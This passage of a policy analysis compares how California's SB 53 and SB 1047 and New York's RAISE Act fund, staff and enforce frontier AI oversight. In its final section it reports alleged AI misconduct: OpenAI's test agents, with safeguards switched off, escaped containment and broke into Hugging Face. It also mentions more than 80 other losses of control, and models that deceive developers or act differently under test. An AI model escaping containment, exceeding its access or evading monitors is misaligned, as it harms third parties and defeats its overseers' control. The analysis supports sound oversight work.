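Developers' fees would have funded the division. The fees would have gone into a separate account, the Frontier Model Division Programs Fund, and the division could have spent them only after the Legislature appropriated them each year.

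The section of the final bill that would have created the board does not authorize fees. Any penalties the Attorney General won in court would have gone into the Public Rights Law Enforcement Special Fund, according to the text on CalMatters. That fund supports the Attorney General's work, so GovOps and the board would have received none of its money.

The appropriations committees of both houses placed SB 1047 on their "suspense files", where they hold expensive bills until they decide which may proceed. Gillmore (2024) reported in *California Bill to Regulate Artificial Intelligence Heats up AI Debate* that the Assembly committee's staff put the cost at up to $10 million a year. The cost could have been higher, depending on how many staff the state needed and how many lawsuits followed.

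That estimate covers the whole bill, so it does not show what the board alone would have cost. It also seems to be based on the July draft, which still included the division. BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* dates the Assembly committee's analysis to 5 August, ten days before the committee approved the bill with the amendments that removed the division. The final version would probably have cost somewhat less, although GovOps would still have had to write regulations and guidance every year.

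### What California budgeted for SB 53

SB 53 does not charge developers for oversight. The bill's estimated cost changed as legislators moved work between agencies. In August 2025, the bill still sent incident reports to the Attorney General, who runs the state's Department of Justice. The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025) reported that the department expected to spend about $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that. This would have paid for outside consultants and eight staff, including attorneys, analysts and computer specialists. The department told the committee that it could not absorb the work without new money.

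Cal OES then took over the incident reports. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill's 5 September version, estimated that the office might need a few million dollars a year, plus a possibly significant one-time sum to set up the reporting system. The Department of Technology's yearly review of definitions might cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The Department of Justice's costs would depend on how many cases it brought, but the analysis suggested at least a few hundred thousand dollars if the department hired enforcement staff. GovOps expected to spend $2.5 million planning CalCompute, the public computing cluster.

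Governor Newsom's proposed budget for 2026–27 gave most of the oversight money to the lawyers. The California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026) lists two requests for SB 53, both from the General Fund, which holds the state's general tax revenue:

- for Cal OES, $618,000 a year and two posts
- for the Department of Justice, $2.2 million in the first year, $2.1 million a year after that, and eight posts

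The Department of Justice wanted eight posts, as it had in August 2025, even though it no longer had to receive and review incident reports. It may have needed all eight to handle lawsuits and employees' warnings, or it may have kept its old estimate.

Cal OES, which did have to review the reports, would have received two posts in an agency of 1,914. The same budget requested slightly more, $668,000 and three posts, to help cities and counties plan for household pets in evacuations. Newsom's administration told the committee that late amendments had kept Cal OES's costs out of the estimates made while the bill was before the Legislature. This is only partly right, because the September analysis included a rough figure, which was well above what Newsom requested.

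The $618,000 was also supposed to cover the channel for internal-use summaries. Three business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, had opposed SB 53 unless amended and warned that Cal OES would need "ironclad safeguards" to keep this information from criminals and foreign adversaries. The office can get help from its existing cybersecurity center, but two people is a small staff to build and run a system that hackers would have good reason to attack.

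These figures are requests, which legislators may have changed. In March, the Senate committee's staff recommended leaving both requests open. Legislative leaders and Newsom announced a final agreement on 26 June 2026. The California Assembly Budget Committee's *Floor Report of the 2026-27 Budget* (2026) describes the agreement as an effort to balance the General Fund for two years and reduce the deficits expected after that. A new program funded by general taxes was therefore competing for money in a tight year.

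Cal OES probably had to run the reporting system with existing staff for the law's first six months. Legislators passed the 2025–26 budget in June 2025, before they gave the office a role in the bill, so that budget probably contained no money for the new work. Newsom's request covers the fiscal year that began on 1 July 2026.

### How New York's levy works

Section 1428 of the General Business Law, in the New York State Senate's text, directs DFS to charge large frontier developers "pro rata shares" of the cost of administering the RAISE Act. The charges cover "all direct and indirect costs". Direct costs would include DIGIT's staff salaries and fees for any outside experts. Indirect costs would include part of the rent, computer systems and legal services that DIGIT shares with the rest of the department.

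The section sets no upper limit on the levy. Smaller frontier developers pay nothing, although DIGIT has to handle their incident reports as well.

The levy probably does not pay for lawsuits. DFS collects it to cover the cost of "administering" the act, and the Attorney General, who brings the lawsuits, runs a separate office. If so, Attorney General James would have to fund her new AI unit from her own budget. DFS also could not use the levy for the wider work on chatbots and online pricing that Governor Hochul first had in mind for DIGIT, because the levy covers only duties under this act.

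A company that does not pay its assessments on time faces a fairly mild penalty. After a hearing, DIGIT can charge it "an amount equal to the assessments owed". The daily fine for missing or false disclosure statements does not apply to unpaid assessments.

The wording could mean that the company pays only what it already owed, in which case it would lose nothing by waiting for the hearing, since the section does not add interest. But the charge comes "in addition to any other penalty or liability", so DIGIT could argue that the company owes twice the original bill. The stronger incentive to pay is that a company may not operate in New York unless it pays.

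### What are the shares proportional to?

The act does not specify how to calculate a company's "pro rata" share. The term normally means in proportion to some measure, such as revenue or computing power, and the choice of measure could make a company's bill many times larger or smaller.

DFS has long experience with this kind of billing because levies on the companies it supervises pay for nearly all of its work. Section 206 of New York's Financial Services Law, which the RAISE Act resembles in part, sets out how DFS charges them. Insurers pay in proportion to the premiums they collected on New York policies in the previous calendar year. For banks, the law lets the superintendent choose "just and reasonable" proportions, and DFS considers a bank's size and how much staff time it requires.

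The RAISE Act includes the levy from the start, which avoids the delay DFS faced with virtual-currency firms. DFS began licensing those firms in 2015 but could not bill them for their supervision until the legislature changed the law in 2022. In 2023 it adopted a regulation on how to bill them.

The closest equivalent to the insurance formula would be a charge based on revenue from New York customers. If DFS charged for staff time, as it partly does with banks, developers that report many incidents would pay more, which might discourage them from reporting borderline cases.

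A legislature can settle such questions in the statute. Cal OES runs California's 9-1-1 system on a surcharge on phone lines. The law sets the surcharge by dividing the system's authorized spending by the number of eligible lines, up to a cap of 80 cents per line per month, according to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee. The current charge is 41 cents. New York's act has neither a formula nor a cap.

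### A worked example

The following figures are invented. Suppose DIGIT costs $12 million a year and four large developers operate in New York. That budget would pay for an office of 40 people at about $300,000 per post, roughly what California's requests for SB 53 work out to. In the last two columns, company D's revenue has fallen to $400 million, so it is no longer a large frontier developer.

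| Company | Yearly revenue | Equal shares | Shares by revenue | Equal shares after D drops out | Shares by revenue after D drops out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $60 billion | $3 million | $7.2 million | $4 million | $7.27 million |
| B | $30 billion | $3 million | $3.6 million | $4 million | $3.64 million |
| C | $9 billion | $3 million | $1.08 million | $4 million | $1.09 million |
| D | $1 billion at first | $3 million | $120,000 | Nothing | Nothing |

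If the companies pay equal shares, company D at first pays 0.3% of its revenue and company A only 0.005%. If their shares are proportional to revenue, every company pays 0.012%.

DIGIT costs the same after D leaves, so the other three cover D's share. Each of them pays another $1 million if the shares are equal. If the shares are based on revenue, A's bill rises by about $70,000 and the other two bills rise by less. D's relief would come a year late, because the revenue test uses the preceding year's figure.

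Equal shares also create a large jump in what a company owes at the threshold. If a fifth company's revenue rose just above $500 million while the original four were still paying, it would owe $2.4 million, compared with about $60,000 if shares were based on revenue.

But dividing the cost by revenue makes the smaller companies' bills depend more on the largest company. If A stopped operating in New York, B's bill would rise from $3.6 million to $9 million.

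Revenue is also a crude measure of how much AI a company develops. The $500 million test counts the revenue of affiliates, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, earns most of its money from advertising. If DFS used the same measure for the levy, Google would pay a large share of the cost because of its search business. California's working group on frontier models had warned that thresholds based on a company's size may not separate the company's AI work from the rest of its business, and SB 53's opponents quoted that warning to the California Legislature.

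### Is it safer to take industry's money?

The main argument for a levy is that it protects a regulator from cuts when tax revenue falls. Cutting DIGIT's funding would save New York's taxpayers nothing, so a governor with a deficit has little reason to cut it. Another argument is that it is fair for the companies that create the risk to pay for its oversight. The main argument against a levy is that a regulator may be lenient with companies that pay its salaries, especially if only a few companies fund it.

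The federal Office of Thrift Supervision is probably the best-known example of that danger. It regulated savings banks and was funded by levies on them, and a bank could switch regulators by changing its type of charter. A US Senate investigation found that Washington Mutual alone supplied 12 to 15% of the office's revenue between 2003 and 2008. The office was lenient about the bank's risky mortgage lending until the bank collapsed in 2008, and Congress abolished the office two years later.

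The Office of Thrift Supervision lost income when a bank left. DIGIT is in a better position in this respect, because a developer can't choose a different regulator and keep its New York customers. Even if a developer did leave the state, DFS could collect the full cost from the remaining developers.

DFS itself is decent evidence that a regulator can take an industry's money and still be tough on it. In 2012 it threatened to revoke the New York license of Standard Chartered, a large British bank, over transactions with Iran, and the bank agreed to pay $340 million. But DFS supervises thousands of companies, so it risks little by angering one of them. Probably fewer than a dozen companies will fund DIGIT, and they may well agree with one another about how strict it should be.

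Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two huge mortgage companies, are a closer match. They paid the whole cost of their federal regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight, but Congress still had to approve its budget every year. In 2006 the regulator reported that, while it was investigating Fannie Mae's accounts, the company's executives had used lobbyists to try to get Congress to cut the regulator's funding until its director was replaced. In 2008 Congress created a new regulator whose levy does not need yearly approval.

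New York has kept the weaker arrangement. Developers pay for DIGIT, but the governor and legislature will decide each year how much it may spend, because the state's constitution forbids any agency to spend money without an appropriation. A developer that wanted a smaller DIGIT would therefore do better to lobby the governor and legislature than to withhold its payment. Such lobbying seems a greater risk than DIGIT being lenient with developers out of gratitude.

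A separate account does not fully protect money either. California keeps penalties from consumer-protection lawsuits in a fund that the Attorney General can use to bring more of them. The state borrowed $130 million from the fund for the General Fund in 2024–25 and $150 million in 2025–26, according to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee. The committee expected the fund's balance to fall from $216 million to $1.9 million over two years. The loans have no mandatory repayment date, though the state plans to repay them around 2027–28. There is less reason to borrow from DIGIT's levy, because it should raise only what the office costs.

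A levy can also weaken the pressure to keep costs down. California's new 9-1-1 system, funded by the surcharge on phone lines, has cost $456.6 million since 2019. Cal OES originally estimated $132 million over five years and now expects to finish in 2030, eight years late. The pandemic and technical failures caused much of the delay, so the surcharge is at most part of the explanation. A handful of AI companies with large legal departments would be much quicker to question an inflated bill from DFS than phone customers are to notice a few extra cents.

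On balance, the levy seems a better way to fund DIGIT than general taxes, mainly because the sums are too small to matter much to the companies but large enough that a legislature might cut them. A published formula would improve the levy, since developers could then check their bills and DFS could not easily favor one of them.

California may face the same choice if it expands its oversight. A proposed ballot measure would create a state AI commission to register companies, certify independent evaluators and issue emergency orders. The California Attorney General's *Fiscal Impact Estimate Report* estimates that the measure would probably cost tens of millions of dollars a year, which fees, levies and penalties would generally cover. The cost would be many times what Newsom requested for SB 53. GovOps's November 2026 proposals would require some of the same work.

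## Do these bodies have the technical expertise?

The state offices that receive developers' reports probably have little expertise in frontier AI so far. California has not disclosed who handles SB 53 reports or how many people do, and New York's DIGIT has announced only one full-time hire. Neither law requires much technical judgment from these offices, so the shortage is less serious than it sounds. New York is also setting up a research center that could supply some of the missing expertise, but the RAISE Act gives the center no right to examine a company's models.

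### What the work demands

The hardest task is judging whether a developer's safety framework is adequate. A framework might promise that the company will hold back any model that could seriously help a novice make a biological weapon. A reviewer has to know whether the company's tests would detect such help. A model's score on a multiple-choice virology exam, for example, is weak evidence of whether it can coach someone through a failed experiment. Judging the tests takes knowledge of both biology and AI testing.

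A risk assessment can mislead in other ways. A low score may mean that a model lacks a dangerous ability, or that the testers didn't try hard enough to bring it out. Some models also behave differently when they detect a test. If a summary gives the result without the method, even an expert can't tell which explanation is right.

Telling a serious incident from a minor one is often easier. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident involve deaths, injuries or damage, so an official with no background in AI could usually see that something serious had happened, though finding the cause might take an expert. The fourth kind, in which a model deceives its developer, is harder to judge because somebody has to decide whether the deception is a sign of real danger or a quirk the developer can easily train away.

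| Task | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a safety plan is adequate | No public body, unless the Attorney General sued | Nobody | Nobody |
| Receiving summaries of risk from internal use | No such summaries | Cal OES | DIGIT |
| Sorting incident reports | Attorney General | Cal OES | DIGIT |
| Testing models | No public body | Nobody | Nobody |

A California State Assembly analysis notes that SB 53 sets no particular standards for what developers disclose. Cal OES therefore has no legal standard for rejecting a weak framework, and it needs less technical expertise than an inspector would.

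*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a guide to implementing SB 53 whose lead writer was Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, describes the law more generously. According to the guide, the law relies on companies, which hold much of the expertise, to design their own safety practices, while government bodies can verify what the companies claim. The point about verification seems too strong, because the law gives no agency the power to inspect a developer. But the guide is right that the state has to decide early how to sort information about incidents, which takes some skill.

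For Cal OES and DIGIT, finding staff with the right expertise is harder than keeping up with the reading. If ten large developers each send a summary every three months, each office will receive 40 a year, which a handful of good people could read closely. Between them, those people would need to understand biology, computer security and the training of large models.

### Would SB 1047's experts have been enough?

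The Board of Frontier Models would have had seats reserved for specialists in weapons, AI safety and infrastructure security. But after legislators removed the Frontier Model Division, the bill no longer guaranteed the board any technical staff. Members would probably have worked part-time, since the bill barred them only from jobs incompatible with the role.

If each of the nine members had worked two days a month, together they would have supplied 216 working days a year, slightly less than one full-time employee. They would have had to review all of GovOps's yearly drafts in that time, and would have spent much of it in meetings that all nine attended.

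Part-time experts can work well when full-time staff analyze the evidence for them first. The US Food and Drug Administration asks committees of outside doctors and statisticians to vote on some new drugs, often after a single day's meeting. Before the meeting, agency reviewers spend months on the company's trial data and write a briefing. The board would have had similar support only if GovOps had hired specialists to draft the regulations, which it could have done if the Legislature had paid for them.

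The seats would probably have been enough for the board's formal job of approving or refusing GovOps's drafts. They would have done little to help with incident reports, because the board would not have received them.

### Who does the work in California?

Developers submit their SB 53 reports through an online portal linked from the California Cybersecurity Integration Center's page on the Cal OES website, which suggests that the center handles the reports. Its analysts should be able to understand a report about stolen model weights, but there is less reason to expect them to know how to assess a report about a model that hid its reasoning during training.

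Governor Newsom requested two positions at Cal OES for this work in his 2026–27 budget, but the office doesn't seem to have said whether it has filled them. On its careers page, Cal OES invites applications from telecommunications engineers and disaster assistance specialists. It appears to have no public job notice for an SB 53 position and no public contract with outside AI evaluators.

The team probably includes Michael Chen, who helped write *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues' detailed guide to the law. The guide notes that he worked on it at the University of Oxford and is now at Cal OES. It doesn't give his job there, but the job probably involves AI. His knowledge of the law would be useful to the office that runs it. Mark Ghilarducci, a former director of Cal OES, advised on the guide.

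Cal OES may have a good reason not to identify individual staff, since foreign spies would be interested in anyone who can read the internal-use summaries. A headcount would reveal much less, and legislators need one to know whether the office can do the job they gave it.

In 2025 the California Legislature considered a bill, SB 69, that would have required the Attorney General's office to build up expertise in AI. According to LegiScan's *Bill Text*, the office would have had to designate a team for AI issues and recruit or train staff with specialized knowledge of machine learning. CalMatters' *SB 69* (2025) shows that a committee held the bill back on 29 August 2025.

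Attorney General Bonta nevertheless planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, November 2025). He told Reuters that he was building an AI accountability program (*California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, 2026). The Standard's article of the same title, which includes more of the interview, quotes him as saying that the office was "beefing up" its in-house expertise.

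It is unclear how many technologists have joined. The SB 53 budget request was for eight posts in a department that has 6,093, according to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee. If the department hires the mix of staff it planned in 2025, perhaps two or three of the eight will have a technical background.

The program's early work also concerned a different kind of harm. In the interview, Bonta talked about sexualized images made with xAI's chatbot, Grok, and about chatbots that tell young people how to kill themselves. Investigators can recognize those harms by looking at the chatbot's output, but to show that a developer broke its own safety framework, they might have to reconstruct how its engineers tested a model.

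Bonta's November 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI is some evidence that his office can handle a case about AI agents escaping control. It is weaker evidence of technical skill, because one of the central allegations rests on what OpenAI is said to have admitted.

GovOps has relied on four temporary advisers. The Governor of California's announcement of the November proposals describes two of them as having directly relevant experience. Rob Reich had been a senior adviser to the US AI Safety Institute, and Gillian Hadfield works on AI alignment and the design of regulation. Outside advisers suit a report that GovOps had two months to write, but carrying out the report's proposals would take permanent staff.

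### New York's first hires

Governor Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time hire, deputy director Marc Gilman, on 21 September 2026. According to Spangler, Gilman is a technology lawyer who formerly headed compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company in California, and teaches compliance at Fordham Law School. Theta Lake's software checks employees' calls and messages for rule violations, and many of its customers are financial firms, so Gilman should find DFS familiar.

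He seems a sensible choice for the first job. DIGIT had to design a registration form, open a portal and prepare to receive confidential reports within about three months. A compliance lawyer also knows how a company can write a policy that sounds stricter than it is. But nothing in his published background suggests he has tested AI models or studied biological weapons, so he will need colleagues who have. As of early December, the state does not appear to have announced a director or any further hires.

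DIGIT can get some help from the rest of DFS. Insurance Journal's *New York Financial Services Regulator Launches New Platform, Boosts Staffing* (2025) reported that DFS had 1,359 employees and a $345 million budget in March 2025. The department had hired or promoted more than 1,000 people in three years, including its first chief technology officer, so it has experience recruiting. But its employees already oversee more than 3,000 financial institutions, and DFS hired most of them for their knowledge of finance.

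Attorney General James also chose a lawyer, Cristy Phillips, to lead her new AI unit, ASSET. StateScoop reports that Phillips was previously special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division. That division handles consumer fraud and technology cases, which is good preparation for running a unit that takes companies to court. James does not seem to have said how many technologists ASSET will employ.

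Employees of AI companies may provide some of the knowledge James's lawyers lack. In September, her office publicized a portal where tech workers can report dangerous and potentially illegal AI development. Someone who worked on a model can tell an investigator which test results to request, while an outside expert might take weeks to work that out. But the office can't count on such tips because it doesn't control who comes forward.

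### The research center at Binghamton

Most of New York's technical knowledge may end up outside both offices. On 10 November 2026 Hochul launched the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, part of the State University of New York (SUNY). The center will connect more than 80 scientists, who will stay at their own institutions around the state, according to *New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University* (2026). Its interim co-directors are Greg Morrisett, dean of Cornell Tech, and Jeannette Wing, Columbia University's executive vice president for research.

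Donors led by Tom Secunda, a Binghamton graduate and co-founder of Bloomberg, gave $30 million. SUNY has contributed an initial $25 million for research, and the state is adding money for buildings and running costs. The scientists can also use Empire AI, the state's $500 million computing program for researchers.

The center plans to test the most advanced models and develop tools and standards for testing them. CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (2026) lists some of the questions, such as whether people can manipulate a system and whether it can produce dangerous results. The center also plans work on biosecurity, computer hardware security, and mathematical methods for proving that a system behaves as intended. Much of this research is long-term and won't help DIGIT interpret a report next spring.

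The center will also work with DIGIT at the state's request. Its help could be useful for reviewing frameworks, since developers publish them and any scientist can comment on them. For instance, a biologist could tell DIGIT whether a company's test for weapons knowledge is sound. Sharing the internal-use summaries would be harder, because DIGIT would have to decide whether a university scientist counts as authorized personnel.

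Testing the models will be harder than reading about them, because the act does not require developers to give anyone access. Researchers can use a released model as any customer does. But the company may suspend their accounts if they keep asking about pathogens, and customers normally can't test a version with the safeguards removed. Researchers couldn't test models that a company runs only internally unless it agreed to share them.

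Hochul said the stakes were "too high to simply take AI companies at their word", and her office calls the center's testing independent. *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says* (Spangler, 2026) puts "independent" in quotation marks. The claim looks fairly sound as far as funding goes. The announced funds come from philanthropists and the state, and Secunda has no obvious reason to protect OpenAI or Anthropic, although Bloomberg uses AI in its products. The other donors could matter more, and press coverage of the launch does not name them. Some of the 80 scientists may also have research grants from AI companies, since they keep their university jobs. The center could address this by publishing a list of such ties.

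Access to models is a bigger problem for the center's independence. If researchers need a company's permission to test its next model, they have a reason not to embarrass it over the current one. The legislature could remove that pressure by giving the center a legal right to test models. The center also relies partly on state money, which makes it less independent of the governor than of industry.

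### How the states compare with national institutes

Two national bodies already do much of what Hochul wants from the center. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, and the UK AI Security Institute both test frontier models, sometimes before release.

In 2025, the British institute had more than 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million ($88 million) a year, about 30 times what Newsom requested for both Californian agencies' work on SB 53. The $55 million from the Binghamton center's donors and SUNY would fund the British institute for less than eight months, though the universities already pay their scientists' salaries.

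CAISI has had much less money. Congress gave its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, $10 million in 2024. The draft Great American AI Act would authorize $100 million a year for CAISI, according to StateScoop. If Congress passed the draft with its current ban on state AI laws, the federal government would gain expertise while the states would lose much of their reason to hire experts.

The comparison is a little unfair to Cal OES and DIGIT, which receive reports and don't run experiments. It is fairer to the Binghamton center, where the more important difference may be access to models. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in 2024 to let the American institute test new models before release, and the two institutes jointly tested models from both companies that year. The companies had no legal duty to agree, but they benefited because national governments have classified knowledge about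 weapons that a company can't obtain elsewhere. A state university has much less to offer companies in return for access.

### Hiring and borrowing experts

Even the national institutes pay far less than the companies they test. The British institute advertised technical jobs at about £65,000 to £145,000 in 2025, and the ordinary US federal pay scale stops just under $200,000. Frontier developers offer experienced researchers salaries of $300,000 or more, plus shares that can be worth several times that. California's budget requests for SB 53 work out at $260,000 to $310,000 per post, but that has to cover salary, benefits, equipment and other costs.

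*Trust but Verify* had 18 writers and advisers, and their job moves give a rough idea of the competition for experts. Ziosi and colleagues note new employers for six of them. Chen went to Cal OES. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who had helped lead California's working group on frontier models, went to Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser, went to OpenAI. The other three joined a research institute or a charitable funder. The sample is tiny, and people change jobs for many reasons, but a state can evidently lose even the experts who helped shape its law.

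Money isn't decisive, however. The British institute recruited its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It could offer him early access to new models and a large research team. An office that mostly reads short summaries is less attractive to researchers, so giving DIGIT or Cal OES more demanding work might make hiring easier.

Civil-service rules are another obstacle. Some jobs at Cal OES require applicants to take an exam before they can be hired, which may deter a scientist who has an offer from Anthropic. Staffing is also a common problem for states. StateScoop cites a November 2026 report by an association of chief information officers in which 75% of respondents named insufficient staffing as a major challenge. Those officials mostly manage their states' own use of AI, and people who can evaluate a frontier model are even harder to find.

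Both states could instead pay outside testers such as METR and Apollo Research, which look for dangerous abilities and signs of deception in new models. New York could do this more easily because it can pass the cost on to large developers through its levy. The main drawback is that these groups depend on developers for access to models, so they could face the same pressure as the Binghamton center.

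An agency also needs some expertise of its own to supervise the experts it hires. For example, Cal OES used four outside companies for its new 9-1-1 system, and some dispatch centers that switched to it had calls lost or misrouted. Staff of the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee complained that earlier updates from Cal OES had left out or understated serious problems. A bad evaluation of an AI model would be harder to notice than a lost emergency call, because a dangerous model may work well for ordinary customers. GovOps's planned criteria for independent verification organizations may at least help both states decide which testers to trust.

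## What can each body do when something goes wrong?

Cal OES and DIGIT can read a developer's incident report and pass it to other officials, but neither law lets them order the developer to fix anything. A state needs its Attorney General, and usually a judge, to do that. After OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, California took the view that SB 53 did not require a report, and Attorney General Bonta sued under much older laws.

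### Where a report goes

| Step | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives an incident report | Attorney General | Cal OES | DIGIT |
| Ordinary deadline | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | No separate deadline | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority such as the police | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority such as the police |
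| Must the body review it? | No express duty | Yes | Yes |
| Whom the body may tell | No list in the bill | Legislature, governor, federal government, "appropriate state agencies" | "Other governmental entities" |
| Yearly anonymized report | None | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 |

New York's reporting period starts when a developer determines that an incident has occurred or has enough facts to reasonably believe that one has. A developer therefore can't wait for a long internal investigation to finish before reporting. SB 1047 had nearly the same rule. California's SB 53 counts its 15 days from "discovering" the incident and does not mention reasonable belief, so a developer could argue that the period starts only when its engineers are sure. For the same event, New York's deadline should fall at least 12 days before California's.

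All these deadlines depend on the developer noticing that something has happened. Groups such as METR have told Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they are testing, according to CyberScoop. If that monitoring fails, the state won't learn of the incident until an outsider complains.

Neither enacted law sets a deadline for reviewing a developer's report or requires any particular action afterwards. Both offices must accept reports from the public, including companies that a model has attacked, but they do not have to read them.

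Either office may pass on incident reports. In California, Cal OES must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. In New York, DIGIT may consider these risks but doesn't have to, so New York's law is slightly more favorable to sharing. Both laws exempt incident reports from public records requests. SB 1047 would have exempted safety protocols and audit reports but not incident reports, so journalists might have obtained some incident reports unless an ordinary exception applied, such as the one for investigation files.

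New York's law lets DIGIT share the internal-use summaries with other government bodies and directs it to consider sending them to the Attorney General. California's clause on sharing covers incident reports and employees' warnings but does not mention the summaries. If a summary showed that a company was ignoring its own safety framework, it is unclear whether Cal OES could show it to the Attorney General, the only official who can act on it. Cal OES might argue that a lawyer investigating the company has the "specific need to know" that the law requires, but the Legislature could easily have made this explicit.

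New York's law also has a drafting error. It exempts internal-use reports "pursuant to" section 1421 from public records requests, but the duty to send them is in section 1422. The equivalent reference in SB 53 is correct, so somebody probably adapted the clause without checking the number. A court would most likely disregard the mistake.

Neither law expressly requires the offices to publish their yearly reports, though documents sent to a governor and a legislature usually become public. The duty to report begins on 1 January 2027 in California and 1 January 2028 in New York, but the first reports may not be due on those days. SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to give its advice "on or before" 1 January 2027, but requires Cal OES to report only "beginning" on that date. Keeping developers anonymous in the reports will be difficult because there are so few large ones, especially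 after an incident has been in the news.

### What an attorney general can seek

Under both enacted laws, an attorney general can sue a large developer for four things:

- failing to publish or send a required document
- making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with its own framework
- failing to report a critical safety incident
- failing to follow its own framework

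Causing an incident does not in itself violate either law. A developer that follows a weak framework and reports a disaster on time has broken neither, although victims could still sue it for negligence. The false-statement rule also excuses statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time.

California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, while New York's rises to $3 million for repeat violations. Neither law's penalty clause mentions court orders, damages or compensation for victims.

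SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General seek much more, including an injunction (a court order to do something or to stop), damages, punitive damages and "any other relief that the court deems appropriate". The main penalty was up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and up to 30% for later ones. If that computing power cost $500 million, the maximum penalties would have been $50 million and $150 million.

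SB 1047 allowed this penalty only if the violation harmed people or property, involved theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The bill was harsher than SB 53 on dangerous conduct but sometimes milder on missing paperwork. A developer that merely failed to report a near miss might have faced an injunction but no fine, whereas SB 53 allows a fine for any failure to report.

DIGIT's own fines cover only registration violations, and Cal OES cannot fine anyone.

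### Can anyone demand documents or stop a model?

SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General see a developer's full safety protocol and audit report on request. SB 53 gives no agency an equivalent right, and New York's law requires companies to provide only the information that must go in their disclosure statements and reports. DIGIT can send inquiries to a company's registered contact, but the law does not expressly require the company to provide anything in reply. None of the three measures lets an official inspect a laboratory.

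Both attorneys general could already subpoena documents when investigating possible violations of state law. SB 53 and the RAISE Act make this power a little more useful by requiring developers that redact a published document to keep the full version for five years. If a company resists a subpoena, the state must ask a court to enforce it.

Cal OES and DIGIT might be able to use general powers, but this is less certain. California law lets the heads of state departments subpoena records on matters within their jurisdiction, and Cal OES might claim that this now includes AI incidents. DFS can subpoena records and examine the books of the financial firms it supervises. But those powers come from New York's financial laws, while the RAISE Act is part of the General Business Law, so a developer could argue that the powers don't apply. Neither office appears to have tried to use its general powers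 in this way.

None of the three measures would let an official acting alone shut down a model. SB 1047 came closest, because a court could have ordered a shutdown and the developer would already have built the means to carry it out. The enacted laws leave an attorney general to seek an order under another statute, such as California's unfair competition law or New York's law on repeated illegality. In an extreme case, California's governor could proclaim a state of emergency, whose listed causes include cyberterrorism, and commandeer private property. That might be enough to close a data center in California, but not one outside the state.

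### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack. Narayan explains that most were copies of an unreleased research model, and that OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous hacking. The agents escaped their test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face.

The California Attorney General's complaint alleges that hundreds of agents took part in the attack, which lasted about two and a half days. It also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs of an escape in the weeks before. According to the complaint, OpenAI has said that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

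California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define a critical safety incident identically, so the same test applies under both, although the RAISE Act was not yet in force.

| Law | Kind of incident | What is known about July | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or theft of or tampering with them, causing death or injury | No known death or injury | No |
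| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Harm from a catastrophic risk | A cyberattack without human oversight, but no sign of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage | No |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Loss of control causing death or injury | Loss of control, but no known injury | No |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Deceiving the developer to subvert its controls, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk | The agents got past the controls, but perhaps without deceiving anyone | Arguable |
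| SB 1047 | A model acting on its own, other than at a user's request | Nobody seems to have asked the agents to attack Hugging Face | Probably |
| SB 1047 | Theft, escape or misuse of a model's weights | No sign that the weights left OpenAI | Probably not |
| SB 1047 | Critical failure of technical or administrative controls | The test environment did not contain the agents | Yes |
| SB 1047 | Unauthorized use of a model to cause critical harm | No mass casualties or comparable harm | No |

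Only the fourth kind of incident in the enacted laws is open to much debate here. It does not require an injury, but it does require "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer". Agents that find a gap in their restrictions are not obviously deceiving anyone. The case for reporting would be much stronger if the agents had hidden their activity from OpenAI's monitors or given false accounts of it.

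The definition of this kind of incident also excludes behavior during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI was running an evaluation, but the exception seems to cover only tests of whether a model will deceive its developer, and this one tested hacking ability. The exception is therefore a weaker defense for OpenAI than the lack of clear evidence of deception. The last condition, materially higher catastrophic risk, would be easier to meet, since hundreds of agents cooperating in a real attack are decent evidence of it.

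SB 1047's definition fits the incident far better. It did not require an injury and had no exception for evaluations, though the incident had to "demonstrably" increase the risk of critical harm. The same containment failure could have let the agents into a hospital or a power company, so it would seem weak for OpenAI to argue that a break-in at Hugging Face is a long way from mass casualties.

Under SB 1047, OpenAI would probably have had to report the incident to Attorney General Bonta within 72 hours of Hugging Face's warning, or earlier if the signs it allegedly missed were enough for a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred. Bonta could then have requested the company's full safety protocol and asked a court for an order. He might also have heard, as they happened, about many of the more than 80 other losses of control that OpenAI later admitted.

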